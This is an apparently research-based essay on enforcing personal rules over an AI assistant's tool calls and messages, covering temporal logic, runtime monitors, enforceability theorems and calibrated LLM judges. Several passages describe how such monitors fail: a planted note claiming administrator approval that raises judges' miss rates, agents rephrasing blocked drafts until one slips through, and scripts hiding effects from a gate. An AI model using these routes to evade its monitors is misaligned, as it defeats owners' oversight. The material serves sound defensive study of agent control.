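For R2, software could build one monitor in which a confirmation lasts forever and another in which restoring a message cancels the confirmation. The monitors differ on a trace in which the owner confirms a deletion, the agent deletes the message, she restores it, and the agent tries to delete it again. She can decide whether to allow that last deletion without seeing a formula. LLMon, a 2025 system that Andresel and colleagues describe, already does something similar for temporal rules. It generates several readings of a requirement and shows users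 traces on which those readings differ.

In Mitsui's tests with two models on 40 tasks, the method found an input that separated the two readings for 92.5 percent of the planted gaps. The resulting example settled the intended question for 85 percent of the gaps with one model and 90 percent with the other. Mitsui did not test how well people chose between the examples. When a model reviewed a requirement for open questions, it always found the planted one, but it typically listed seven, and most were irrelevant. Users who already approve requests without reading them may not consider that many questions carefully.

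The saved examples can also reveal conflicts between rules. In one of Mitsui's cases, a new rule silently overturned an earlier decision. Neither of the two models detected the conflict in any of five attempts when asked to compare the rules' wording, but rerunning the saved example revealed it.

### Declining to translate

A translator can also decline to return a formula that is likely to be wrong. With an assistant, this causes little inconvenience because the owner sets a standing rule before the agent acts and can rephrase it. Wang and colleagues built SCP-NL2TL to make this decision for any translator, using two warning signs.

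To get the first, one model turns the formula back into English, and another scores how well the result agrees with the original sentence, from 0 to 1. For the second, the translator repeats its work five times, and software finds the largest group of equivalent formulas. The doubt score is the average of the two:

S = ½ [ (1 − agreement) + (1 − largest group / 5) ]

If the agreement is 0.9 and four of the five formulas are equivalent, the score is ½ (0.1 + 0.2) = 0.15. The system returns the formula only if its score is at or below a threshold τ.

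Setting τ requires n earlier translations that someone has already marked as right or wrong. Let R(τ) be the share of all n that would be both accepted and wrong. The system chooses the highest τ for which

n/(n + 1) · R(τ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the risk the user will tolerate. With 600 marked translations and α = 0.10, the threshold may let through at most 59 wrong ones. This method, called conformal risk control, keeps the average rate of accepted errors at or below α as long as new sentences resemble the marked ones.

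GPT-5.2 mistranslated 48 percent of the sentences into signal temporal logic, which adds time limits to LTL. With the error limit α set at 10 percent, SCP-NL2TL accepted 34.7 percent of the formulas. That limit is a share of all requests, including those it declined, so as many as 29 percent of the accepted formulas could still be wrong. On the LTL sentences taken together, it accepted nothing, because even the formulas with the lowest doubt scores included too many errors.

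Repeating the translation still misses many errors. When all five attempts agreed, 37.5 percent of the formulas were wrong. Translating the formula back into English catches some of these errors, but not when the original sentence was ambiguous and the English version sounds just as reasonable.

A more accurate translator can abstain much less often. For a third logic, which describes the positions of objects, Wang and colleagues used a model trained for the task. It was wrong about 15 percent of the time, and SCP-NL2TL accepted 88.9 percent of its formulas at the same 10 percent limit. Today's best general models might do as well on short personal rules. But calibrating the threshold would take hundreds of such rules that people had already translated and marked, and the owner's rules would have to resemble them.

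## Which personal rules can be enforced at all

Even a perfectly translated rule is useless if no gate can enforce it. Whether a gate can enforce a rule depends partly on how well software recognises a stranger or a confirmation, but some rules cannot be enforced even if the software never makes a mistake. To identify those rules, we assume for now that software answers every predicate correctly.

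### Safety and liveness

A rule divides traces, including those that go on forever, into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Let P be the set of acceptable traces. The rule is a safety property if every violation shows at some definite point, after which nothing can repair it. In symbols, for every infinite trace x:

x ∉ P ⇒ there is an n such that, for every continuation y, x₁…xₙ y ∉ P

R2, "delete nothing I have not confirmed", is a safety property. A trace breaks it when the agent deletes a message without the user's confirmation, and a later confirmation doesn't change that. The events up to and including the deletion, x₁…xₙ, are a bad prefix, which means that every trace starting with them breaks the rule.

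A liveness property P requires something to happen eventually, so no finite trace can break it. Every finite trace u has some continuation y for which u y ∈ P. R4, "always answer my mother", is a liveness property because the assistant could still answer next, however long she has waited.

Many ordinary instructions have both a safety part, which forbids something, and a liveness part, which requires something to happen eventually. "Delete the old newsletters once I have confirmed" forbids deleting them before the user confirms and requires deleting them afterward. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider proved in 1985 that every rule about traces can be split into these two parts.

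### Monitors that can only stop a program

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), asked what a monitor can enforce if it sees each step just before the program takes it and can respond only by stopping the program. Such a monitor works under three constraints:

- It sees a single run, so it has to judge each trace on its own, without comparing it with what the program might have done otherwise.
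- It cannot see the future, and the program might end at any moment. If a partial trace is unacceptable, no continuation can be allowed to redeem it.
- It has to reject a bad trace after a finite number of steps.

Any rule that meets all three conditions is a safety property, so a monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties. Schneider pointed out that some of these are still unenforceable, because a monitor may be unable to stop the event that breaks them.

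R3, "do not tell strangers about my health", can fail the condition about single runs, depending on what its owner means. If it only bans sending strangers messages that mention her health, it is a safety property. But she may mean that strangers should not be able to learn about her health from anything the assistant does. Suppose the assistant accepts lunch invitations on her behalf, but offers a phone call instead in weeks when she has hospital treatment. No message mentions her health, yet anyone who knows the pattern can learn something about it from the offer of a call. Whether the offer leaks anything depends on what the assistant would have written if she had been well, which the trace does not contain.

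Schneider's paper uses such limits on information flow as a standard example of a policy that no monitor of this kind can enforce exactly. A monitor can enforce a stricter rule that implies the one the owner wants, such as always offering a call, but that rule also blocks lunches that would have revealed nothing.

### Holding actions back

In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) gave monitors more ways to respond. Besides stopping the program, an edit automaton can suppress a single action and let the program continue, or insert an action of its own. These added powers let it enforce some rules that are not safety properties.

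No finite trace breaks the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", since the confirmation might still come. An edit automaton can enforce this rule by holding each payment in a buffer until the confirmation arrives, then releasing the payment followed by the confirmation. If the confirmation never arrives, the automaton never releases the payment, so the actions that reach the outside world satisfy the rule in both cases.

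This works only if the payment can wait. An agent that needs the payment's result before it can continue may never reach the step that would produce the confirmation.

### When an action cannot be undone

Ray asks what remains enforceable when a gate has to decide on each action at once and cannot take it back. He sets two requirements for the gate:

- It is sound if the actions it lets through never break the rule, whatever the agent proposes.
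- It is transparent if it lets every action through unchanged, at the moment the agent proposes it, whenever the agent's proposals comply with the rule.

Either requirement is easy to meet alone, because a gate can be sound for any prohibition by blocking everything or transparent by allowing everything.

Ray's Theorem 1 determines when a gate can meet both. Let P be a rule that at least one trace satisfies, let Π be the predicates whose answers the gate can look up, and let Good(P) be the set of finite traces that contain no bad prefix. Then:

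a gate can enforce P ⇔ P is a safety property and Good(P) ∈ RA[T; Π]

RA[T; Π] is the class of rules that an automaton can track using finitely many states, a fixed number of slots for data such as names, and counters that it can attach to keys such as recipients. T is the set of tests the automaton may apply to the data and counters. If the gate may be any computer program, the second condition becomes that some program can decide whether any given finite trace is good.

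Ray proves that the conditions are sufficient by running the automaton alongside the agent and blocking any action that would take the automaton into a bad state. This gate is sound because it lets only good traces through, and a blocked call has no outside effect. It is transparent because a compliant agent never proposes an action that leads to a bad state.

The other direction is a proof by contradiction:

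1. Suppose a gate is sound and transparent for a rule that is not a safety property. Then some infinite trace x breaks the rule even though every finite part of it is also the beginning of a compliant trace.
2. Let the agent propose the events of x in order. When it proposes event t, the gate knows only the events up to that point.
3. Some compliant trace starts with exactly the same events. Transparency requires the gate to allow event t in that trace, so it has to allow it here too.
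4. The gate therefore allows every event of x. Since x breaks the rule, the gate is not sound after all.

The rule must therefore be a safety property. The gate provides the automaton for Good(P), which runs on any finite trace and rejects it at the first event the gate does not allow.

Ray's formal definition of soundness is slightly too weak for this argument. It requires only that the gate allow no bad prefix. A liveness property has no bad prefixes, so a gate that allows everything would count as sound. The proof works if soundness also requires that every infinite trace the gate allows satisfy the rule.

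The payment rule shows how irreversibility limits what a gate can enforce. If the gate blocks a proposed payment, it interferes with an agent that was about to confirm, so it is not transparent. If the gate allows the payment, the agent may keep doing other things forever without confirming, so the gate is not sound. Ray proves that neither replacing the payment with another action nor deciding at random helps.

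An owner can get around this by tightening the rule to "make no payment before I confirm it", which has the same form as R2, or by using tools that delay the irreversible step. A mail program that keeps messages in an outbox for ten minutes gives the gate a buffer, as YoloFS does for changes to files. So whether a gate can enforce a rule depends on the tools as well as the wording.

### Checking whether a rule ever applies

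An enforceable rule protects nobody if the situation it describes never arises. For example, if an owner forbids payments to anyone whose total for the day is below zero, her rule will never block a payment. Software that caught such mistakes when she wrote the rule would be useful.

Ray proves that no program can determine for every rule whether it can ever block something, if rules may use two counters that can be raised, lowered and tested for zero. A machine with two such counters can carry out any computation, so Ray constructs a rule whose monitor runs one instruction of an arbitrary program each time the agent takes a certain action, and enters a bad state when the program halts. The rule can block something only if the program halts, and no general method can determine whether programs halt.

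The problem becomes decidable, meaning that a check always finishes, for a restricted class of rules that includes spending caps and bans that take effect when the user revokes access. Counters in this class only go up, and a rule may compare a counter only with a fixed number. For a cap of $200 in whole dollars, the checker needs to distinguish only the totals from 0 to 200 and "more than 200", because a total above the cap can never fall back below it. It also needs to examine only one recipient, because the recipients' counters are independent and all work the same way. The check can still take a long time in the worst case.

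Some natural rules fall outside this class. For example, "Never let this month's spending exceed this month's income" compares two rising totals whose difference can go up and down. A gate could still enforce this rule with two additions and a comparison. Undecidability limits what software can establish in advance about arbitrary rules, but software can still run a particular one.

### The four rules

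R1, "send no one more than $200 a day", is a safety property that needs arithmetic. With a running total for each recipient k and day d, written spent(k, d), the gate allows a payment of v only if

spent(k, d) + v ≤ 200

If the agent sends $120 to Alice and $120 to Bob on Monday, both payments go through. A further $90 to Alice would bring her total to $210, so the gate blocks it, but the same payment would pass on Tuesday. Each day starts a new counter, so the gate never has to reset one, but it must take the date from a clock the agent cannot change.

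R2 is a plain safety property, and the gate enforces it by storing one fact per message. R3 is a safety property if it bans certain messages and the gate can look up whether the recipient is a stranger and whether the text concerns her health. In Ray's terms, R3 is enforceable relative to those two predicates.

R4 is a liveness property, so no gate can enforce it. Adding a deadline, as in "answer my mother within 24 hours", makes it a safety property, because a breach then occurs at a definite moment. A monitor can report the breach, but a gate cannot prevent it, because a gate cannot stop time from passing. Schneider gives the same kind of example of an unenforceable safety property, a rule that nobody may have to wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource.

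In 2012, Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, built this into the theory by separating events that a monitor can prevent from events it can only observe, such as clock ticks. They compare two rules:

- After a failure, nobody may log in for at least three units of time. A monitor can enforce this by counting ticks and refusing logins until enough have passed.
- Every request must lead to a delivery within three units of time. After a request and three ticks, the trace still complies. The fourth tick breaks the rule, and the monitor cannot refuse it.

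A monitor can enforce a rule only if each violation becomes unavoidable at an event the monitor could have prevented. Basin and colleagues prove that a program can check this in advance for any rule that a finite automaton can express. An assistant's settings page could therefore warn an owner that the monitor can track a deadline but cannot guarantee that it is met.

The rule becomes enforceable if its deadline counts the agent's actions instead of hours, but enforcing it doesn't guarantee a reply. Under "answer my mother within your next 20 actions", the gate can allow 19 other actions and then refuse everything except a reply. If the agent stops at that point, it hasn't broken the rule, because it never takes a 20th action.

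A monitor that can insert actions could send a standard acknowledgement after 23 hours, which would satisfy the rule "answer my mother's emails within a day" if the owner counts that as an answer. Another option is to add a prohibition, such as "email nobody else while a message from my mother has waited more than a day". A gate can enforce this by blocking the agent's other emails, and the delay may alert the owner to the problem, but the gate cannot make the agent reply.

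### What different rule languages can express

A rule may be enforceable in principle but impossible to write in the language a particular product offers. Propositional past-time LTL, which Havelund and Roşu's monitors use, has no variables for data, so R2 needed a separate copy for each message. It also cannot add, so even for one recipient, a formula for R1 would have to list the combinations of payments that total more than $200.

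Metric first-order temporal logic adds variables, so one formula can cover every message, and time limits, so a confirmation can expire. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, used it to check recorded runs of language-model agents. One of their rules has the same form as R2:

G ∀a ( destructive(a) → O approved(a) )

The basic logic has no operator for sums, but an extension does.

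Agent-C's operators relate a call to one other call at a time. They can express R2 but cannot add up a series of payments, so R1 needs a lookup function for the day's total. Agent-C's After operator can express duties, but only an action by the agent can trigger them. For example, a rule could require the agent to reply after it opens a message from the owner's mother, but the agent could avoid this duty by leaving the message unopened.

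AgentSpec leaves anything that depends on history to custom code. The last row of the table describes the automata in Ray's theorem.

| Language | R1: daily cap | R2: confirm first | R3: health and strangers | R4: answer my mother |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Needs custom code | Needs custom code | Needs custom code | Custom code can check when the task ends |
| Propositional past-time LTL | Impractical | Yes, one copy per message | Yes, given the predicates | No |
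| Metric first-order temporal logic | With an extension for sums | Yes | Yes, given the predicates | Detects a missed deadline |
| Agent-C | Needs a lookup function | Yes | Needs lookup functions | Only as a duty that follows one of the agent's own calls |
| Keyed-counter automata | Yes | Yes | Yes, given the predicates | No |

For personal rules, keyed counters seem to best match what a gate can do. They handle R1 and R2 directly but not R4, which no gate could enforce. But an owner would need another program to present the counters in a form she could use.

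A more expressive language helps only if the trace contains the events its rules mention. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues applied five general rules, each requiring approval for one kind of risky action, to recorded runs from the AgentDojo benchmark. The rules flagged 70.1 percent of successful attacks, but also 36 of 123 harmless runs. AgentDojo's recordings contain no approvals, so the rule against destructive actions without approval flagged every destructive action. In the banking tasks, the rules flagged 97.4 percent of successful attacks and 79.2 percent of harmless runs, because legitimate users also ask to move money. A keyword filter would have flagged the same runs. To benefit from R2, the owner needs an assistant that records each of her confirmations as a separate event.

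### How much of a written policy simple checks can cover

Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, examined written policies for three specialised agents to see how many of the requirements ordinary code could enforce. Two policies came from existing benchmarks, and language models generated the third, for a medical agent. The researchers set aside sentences that required nothing of the agent, classified the remaining 126 by hand, and wrote checks for those they considered enforceable.

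| Agent | Enforceable requirements |
|---|---|
| Customer service | 42 of 51 (82%) |
| In-car voice assistant | 17 of 18 (94%) |
| Medical records | 34 of 57 (60%) |
| All three | 93 of 126 (74%) |

Only five of the 93 needed temporal logic or software that tracks where information goes. Simple measures covered the rest, such as comparing a call's details with a database, requiring a fixed confirmation step, or replacing the model's wording with a preset message.

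One likely reason is that a company's database already stores the relevant history. To stop an agent from cancelling a flight the customer has already taken, a program can look up the booking without the trace. R1 would be just as simple to enforce if the owner's bank reported how much she had sent each person that day. But a mail service is unlikely to record which deletions she has confirmed, so a gate for R2 would have to keep that history itself.

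The 33 requirements that code could not enforce fell into four groups. Some concerned tone and manner, and others prohibited the agent from making things up. A third group set the order of steps, such as asking for a customer's details before asking about the trip. The last group depended on common sense, such as a rule against offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it.

Hong and colleagues suggest that a cruder rule can sometimes replace one that needs common sense. For example, the software could block compensation until the customer replies with exactly the word "compensation". Similarly, the owner could replace R3 with a rule that the assistant needs her approval to email anyone who isn't on a list. That rule is easy to enforce, but it would also hold up a harmless note to a plumber who isn't on it.

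The 74 percent figure is a poor guide to what individuals would ask for, because all three policies were for agents with a narrow job and a fixed set of tools. Hong and colleagues also reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security, 55 of which tested general-purpose agents. They classified none of those 55 as having general rules precise enough to verify, and they argue that such rules are hard to list for an agent that might do anything. This is a serious problem for a company that needs a complete policy, but less so for an owner who wants four particular limits and accepts some risk elsewhere.

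### When two rules conflict

Prohibitions on an agent's actions cannot contradict one another, because an agent that does nothing satisfies them all, although too many can make the agent useless. Monitors running side by side enforce all their rules together, as Schneider notes, so an action goes ahead only if every monitor allows it.

A duty can conflict with a prohibition. Suppose the owner tells her assistant to answer her mother's emails within an hour, and also to send no email that she has not approved. Her mother writes at nine, when the owner is on a plane until two and can't approve a reply. The monitor blocks the reply, and the assistant misses the ten o'clock deadline. Because the monitor can block an email but can't make the assistant send one, the prohibition always takes precedence, although the owner never decided that it mattered more.

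Checking the rules in advance may not reveal the conflict. Xiao and colleagues' test would pass this pair of rules because in some traces the owner approves the reply in time. Kamath and colleagues' Agent-C checks before each call that some way of continuing would satisfy the rules, and in this case one exists until the deadline passes.

Agent-C could surprise the owner when an action would leave the agent no way to comply with her rules. Suppose her rules are "after opening a message from my mother, reply to her" and "email only my colleagues". Once the agent had opened a message from her mother, it could not satisfy both rules. Agent-C would therefore stop it from opening the message, so the agent would comply with both rules but leave the message unread.

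The method for computing shields could detect the conflict over the flight in advance. If the model of the environment allows the owner to be out of reach for hours and her mother to write at any time, the method will find that these events can force the agent to break a rule. Software could then show the owner that sequence of events and ask which rule should give way.

If the conflict appears only while the agent is running, the monitor can detect it but not resolve it. Li and colleagues leave that to the software around VIGIL, which can stop the agent, ask the user, or undo recent work in the sandbox and let the agent plan again. None of these helps while the owner is on a flight. She would have needed to decide beforehand, for instance by approving a standard message telling her mother that she is travelling and will write in the afternoon. Sending it satisfies both rules if it counts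 as an answer. She could instead exempt replies to her mother from approval, but then anyone who gained access to her mother's account could get unapproved replies from the assistant.

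## What a guarantee is worth when a rule depends on meaning

The results on enforceability assumed that software answers every predicate correctly. That is reasonable for R1 and R2, which depend on amounts, dates and recorded confirmations, but not for R3, "do not tell strangers about my health". As a formula, R3 might read:

G ( send(m, r) ∧ stranger(r) → ¬about_health(m) )

In words, the assistant must never send a stranger a message about the owner's health. A gate can enforce this formula without error, but the proof takes the values of "stranger" and "about_health" as given. If a judge supplies those values, the guarantee is only as good as the judge's labels. Suppose the assistant writes to a new client, "She can't do Thursdays until the infusions finish." If the judge takes "infusions" to mean tea and labels the message as unrelated to health, the message goes out, even though the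 rule was translated faithfully and the gate worked as designed.

### Missing less means blocking more

Suppose the assistant sends 1,000 messages, and 10 of them break R3. Suppose also that the judge misses 10 percent of the messages that break the rule and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. On average, the gate catches 9 violations, misses 1, and stops about 50 of the 990 harmless messages. So about 85 percent of the messages it stops are harmless.

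If the judge's errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the 10 violations gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. For that chance to be 5 percent, the judge could miss only about 0.5 percent of violations.

Many judges give a score, and the gate blocks anything above a threshold. Suppose the scores fall like this:

| Judge's score | Messages that break R3 | Harmless messages |
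|---|---|---|
| High | 90% | 5% |
| Medium | 8% | 20% |
| Low | 2% | 75% |

Blocking only messages with high scores gives the error rates above. Blocking medium scores as well cuts misses to 2 percent but stops about 248 harmless messages instead of 50. To catch every violation, the gate would have to block everything. The gate can also get error rates between those of the first two settings by blocking a random share of the medium scores. Blocking five in eight of them gives 5 percent misses and 17.5 percent false blocks.

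Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, to show that this is the best available trade. Each miss rate has a lowest possible rate of false blocks, which a gate achieves by first blocking the messages whose scores are most common among violations relative to harmless messages. In the table, a high score is 18 times as common among violations as among harmless messages, while a medium score is less than half as common.

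No combination of judges given the same information can do better than the best possible rule for using it. A second judge helps only if the first uses that information badly. If two judges each have the error rates above and the gate blocks a message whenever either one flags it, the gate misses between 0 and 10 percent of violations and wrongly blocks between 5 and 10 percent of harmless messages, depending on how much the judges' mistakes overlap. Better information, such as the owner's contact list, can reduce one kind of error without increasing the other.

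### What a calibrated certificate promises

An owner might accept some false blocks in return for a firm limit on leaks. Ray shows how to obtain one with conformal risk control, the method that SCP-NL2TL uses to limit translation errors. With n examples of actions that break the rule, the condition on the threshold becomes

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ δ/H

Here k is the number of examples the gate would miss, H is the number of actions in an episode (one run of the agent from start to finish), and δ is the acceptable chance that an episode contains a violation. If future violations resemble the examples, the share of unsafe episodes will be at most δ, averaged over many calibrations and episodes. This holds however good or bad the judge is, because the certificate doesn't limit false blocks. If no other threshold qualifies, the gate blocks everything.

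For an errand of ten messages with a 5 percent limit, δ/H is 0.5 percent. The owner would need at least 199 messages that break her rule, and with only 199, the gate would have to catch them all. If 10 messages in 1,000 break R3, she would need almost 20,000 messages to find that many.

Calibrating on whole errands removes the division by H, so 19 recorded errands could be enough. But it requires the stronger assumption that the recorded errands, taken as wholes, resemble future ones.

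### Twenty-three judges on one test

Ray gave 23 judges the same 132 short texts from the AgentDojo benchmark. Of these, 97 were ordinary user requests and 35 were goals that an attacker might plant. He measured how often each judge scored a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen request, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The results ranged from 0.660 to 0.858. Larger models were not consistently better, and no judge reliably beat Gemma-2-9B, a small open-weight model that scored 0.813.

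He then repeatedly set each judge's threshold on half of the texts and tested it on the other half. With a 5 percent limit on misses, every judge had to block everything, solely because the sample was too small. Half of the 35 attacks is at most 18, and the lowest miss rate that 18 attacks can guarantee without blocking everything is 1/19, or 5.3 percent, even for a perfect judge.

With a 10 percent limit, Gemma-2-9B missed 1 percent of attacks and wrongly blocked 78 percent of ordinary requests. With a 20 percent limit, it missed 13.8 percent of attacks, but the sample was too small to rule out a true miss rate as high as 26 percent.

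The judges had little context for these texts, which were bare instructions rather than tool calls with a history. A second experiment tested whether judges use context when they have it. Each pair had the same action and instruction, and differed only in whether the instruction came from the user or from an untrusted tool's output. A judge with 7 billion parameters rated the unauthorised version as riskier in 96.7 percent of pairs, counting ties as half. A 3-billion-parameter judge scored 56.1 percent, and one with half a billion was at chance. R3 also requires a judge to use context, because a sentence about the owner's surgery may be fine in an email to her sister and a breach in one to a client.

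Attackers can also make a judge miss more violations. When Ray added a 16-token note claiming that an administrator had already approved the action, miss rates rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the 11 judges tested. A certificate calibrated on ordinary violations does not cover these attacks. If an attacker can raise the miss rate by at most η at any threshold, the limit on the rate of unsafe episodes rises from δ to δ + Hη, where H is the number of messages in an episode. For an errand of ten messages, a 20-point increase raises the limit above 100 percent, so the certificate provides no guarantee.

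### What the agent tries after a block

Developers often test a judge on recordings of agents that ran without a gate, so the recordings do not show how an agent responds to a block.

Suppose the assistant has to tell a new landlord why the owner will miss a viewing, and the gate blocks a draft that mentions her surgery. One agent might replace it with a message that she is unavailable, and another with a message that she will be "recovering that week". Both agents would have sent the first draft if there were no gate, so recordings of them without it would be identical. Ray proves that no analysis of such recordings and the judge's scores can always determine how much blocking a safe gate will need.

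An agent that keeps rephrasing also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If the judge has an independent 10 percent chance of missing each violation, at least one of five attempts will get through about 41 percent of the time. This is why it makes sense for Claude Code to ask the user after three consecutive blocks.

A gate can do better if it uses a record of earlier attempts. In a two-step model of an agent that retries, Ray calculated the lowest intervention cost that keeps the risk of a violation at 5 percent. It was 0.551 for a gate that used a record of the first step, 0.863 for one that used only the current score and step, and 1.137 for one with a fixed threshold.

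He also reran a small agent on 949 AgentDojo episodes with two different gates:

| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 45 | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |

The stricter gate nearly eliminated the attacks, but it blocked most of what the agent tried to do. The lighter gate reduced attacks from 45 to 30, a drop that could be due to chance. The agent completed only a quarter of its tasks even without a gate, so these figures are weak evidence of how much a gate would hinder a more capable assistant.

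In a separate comparison of 389 tasks, the lighter gate prevented 29 attacks that succeeded without it, but 22 others succeeded only with the gate in place. The stricter gate prevented 34 attacks, while 5 others succeeded only with it in place. Ray takes these new successes as proof that blocking changed what the agent did next. If the agent's choices are partly random, some of these attacks would also have succeeded if the tasks were rerun without a gate.

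### Labelling tools instead of messages

A system can label each tool once, as Yan's proxy does, so that it doesn't have to judge every action. The proxy's model, Claude Sonnet 5, records what the tool can do, whether it handles sensitive data, and whether it affects anyone besides the user. A tool that reads bank records, for example, is labelled as taking a harmless action and handling sensitive data. The proxy saves these labels and reuses them on every call.

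To test the labels, three people independently classified 120 tools, including many ambiguous or high-stakes ones. Yan used 20 of these to refine the model's instructions and the other 100 to test it. On the 100 test tools, the model's set of actions exactly matched the people's 69.0 percent of the time. Its labels matched theirs 90.0 percent of the time for the main action, 77.8 percent for data sensitivity, and 86.9 percent for effects outside the user's own environment. On all 120 tools, the set of actions matched exactly 72.5 percent of the time with the model and 43.3 percent with keyword matching.

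Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action. The proxy failed to stop 14 percent of the tools the rule covered and wrongly stopped 4 percent of the others. Asking the user whenever the model had low confidence reduced missed tools to 11 percent but increased unnecessary interruptions to 7 percent. Most of the mistakes remained because the model had made them confidently.

These percentages are shares of tools, not of actions. If the owner's main mail tool is among the 14 percent that a "never delete" rule misses, the rule will fail every time the agent deletes something with that tool. But a saved label is easier to correct than a judge's decisions about individual messages, because someone only has to fix it once.

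Saving a label also hides how uncertain it was. When Yan had the model classify ten difficult tools ten times each, five received different action labels on different runs, while the labels for ten clear tools never changed. Only three of the 120 tools fell below the confidence level at which the proxy asks the user. Yan concludes that the classifier is not reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own. Yan did not test it against tools with deliberately misleading descriptions.

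### Harm outside the tool call

Even perfect labels would not cover harm that the assistant does through what it says. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for false statements by its chatbot. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) cites the case as a warning to companies that deploy such systems. A chatbot can mislead a customer without making a tool call. Similarly, an assistant that answers its owner's door intercom could tell a courier that the owner is at dialysis until four. If the software plays the assistant's replies directly, a gate on tool calls never receives that sentence.

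Scripts hide effects from a gate too, as they did in Summer Yue's inbox and in one of the violations that VIGIL missed.

*CaMeLoT* (2026) describes a partial remedy for agents that write their whole plan as a short program before acting. The program must use a restricted form of Python. Software turns it into a finite model that includes every branch and loop, and a model checker exhaustively searches that model for any path that breaks a rule. If it finds one, the software returns the path and prompts the agent for a new plan. In a test with a security analyst's workflow, CaMeLoT accepted the safe plan and rejected all seven unsafe versions the researchers had written.

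CaMeLoT checks the whole plan, so it can also reject a plan that omits a required step, such as a reply to the owner's mother. A gate that checks one call at a time cannot do this. But CaMeLoT's method depends on the restricted language, so it would not help with an arbitrary script that the agent downloads and runs.

### Monitoring the words themselves

When harm is done in words, the monitor has to check the text. TemporalGuard (Cohen and colleagues, 2026) treats a conversation as a trace. According to *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), the system turns each message into propositions and checks them against past-time LTL formulas. A formula could require that the assistant mention an appointment only after the other person has given a password. The formula reliably checks the order, but the system still has to recognise a mention of the appointment, however the assistant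 phrases it.

Alamdari and colleagues divide the work the same way in a system called TRAC. A language model labels the events in each message, and an LTL monitor tracks their order. They found that small labelling models combined with the monitor matched or outperformed leading models that judged whole records without it. The models that judged whole records became less accurate when related events were further apart and when there were more rules.

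This is good evidence for using a formula to check the order of events even when a rule also depends on meaning, though labelling errors remain. One of Alamdari and colleagues' example rules requires a customer-service agent to greet people "warmly" before saying anything else. An LTL formula can check that the greeting comes first, but the labeller still has to classify the greeting as warm or not.

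Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *RvLLM*, let experts define predicates in ordinary language and connect them with simple logic. One rule comes from the regulations for Singapore's trains:

InRailway(x) ⇒ ¬ChewGum(x)

The expert defines ChewGum(x) as "a person x consumes or attempts to consume chewing gum or bubble gum". A language model then reads a passage and labels each predicate true, false or unknown for each person in it. In one example, Alex is chewing gum on a train when it flies out and lands on a stranger's shirt. The model labels ChewGum true for Alex and unknown for the stranger. Ordinary software then finds that Alex broke the rule.

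A research scientist took three days to encode 31 of the 53 regulations. Zhang and colleagues then tested 13 language models on 304 scenarios, nearly all of which contained a violation. These are the results for four of the models:

| Model | Violations found, alone | Violations found, with RvLLM | Safe cases cleared, alone | Safe cases cleared, with RvLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78.3% | 94.0% | 87.0% | 82.6% |
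| GPT-4.1 | 57.7% | 81.1% | 95.7% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 37.0% | 87.2% | 100% | 82.6% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 11.8% | 30.0% | 100% | 100% |

Across all 13 models, detection rose by 15.7 to 50.2 percentage points, while the share of safe cases cleared fell by up to 17.4 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to mistakes by the model that interprets the text.

The scoring favours RvLLM on detection. In the combined system, a scenario counted as a violation if either the model or RvLLM flagged it, so adding RvLLM could raise the number of violations found but not lower it. That improvement has to be weighed against any added false alarms, which the test could measure on only 24 safe scenarios. For an assistant whose messages are nearly all harmless, even a small increase in the false alarm rate would produce more new false alarms than extra violations caught.

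Timing also matters, because nobody can take back a sentence that a stranger has already heard. CRC Monitor stops a model's output when a safety score crosses a calibrated threshold. In one test, it detected 32 percent of harmful conversations, while a rival method detected 54 percent, according to *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*. But CRC Monitor raised its alarms earlier, after about 26 percent of the conversation on average, compared with 55 percent for the rival. An owner enforcing R3 might prefer CRC Monitor for live conversations and the rival for drafts that can wait.

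### When structured predicates are enough

Supporters of formal rules can reply that a well-designed rule often doesn't need a judge. *CaMeLoT* has a rule that an agent may send a direct message only if "recipient_trusted" holds. The software can check this without interpreting the message because it records where each value came from. It trusts an address that the user typed, but not one that the agent extracted from other people's messages. A planted note about an administrator's approval cannot change where an address came from.

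CaMeLoT extends an earlier system, CaMeL, which checks such rules while the agent runs. Software could decide 22 of 28 CaMeL policies just by examining the plan. The other six depended on facts available only at run time, such as who could read a shared file.

Structured predicates also produce false blocks. On 97 AgentDojo tasks that contained no attacks, CaMeL and CaMeLoT each blocked 17. CaMeLoT treats any value of uncertain origin as untrusted, so it can stop an agent from writing to an address found in a message even when the user asked it to. The researchers had switched off the step in which the agent normally repairs a rejected plan, so everyday use might produce fewer blocks.

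The reply holds for rules about amounts, named recipients, and the order or number of tool calls. Kamath and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues mostly tested rules of this kind, which helps explain their high scores. R1 is entirely this kind of rule, and so is R2 if the owner confirms deletions with a button. If she confirms them in conversation, a judge has to decide whether "fine, get rid of those" covers a particular message. For R4, software can check that the assistant sent something to her mother's address, but not that it answered her question.

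R3 is only partly structured. A contact list can stand in for "stranger", but "about my health" has no equally good substitute. The software could treat everything from the owner's clinic as health information, but it would then hold up a note about the clinic's parking and miss a diagnosis she had mentioned to the assistant herself.

Even so, the list leaves the judge far fewer messages to check. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 messages go to people on the list, and all 10 violations are among the other 100. If the judge checks only those 100 and its error rates stay the same, blocking the high scores stops four or five harmless messages instead of 50. The owner could then block the medium scores too. That would stop about 23 harmless messages, still fewer than the original gate, and reduce the miss rate from 10 percent to 2 percent.

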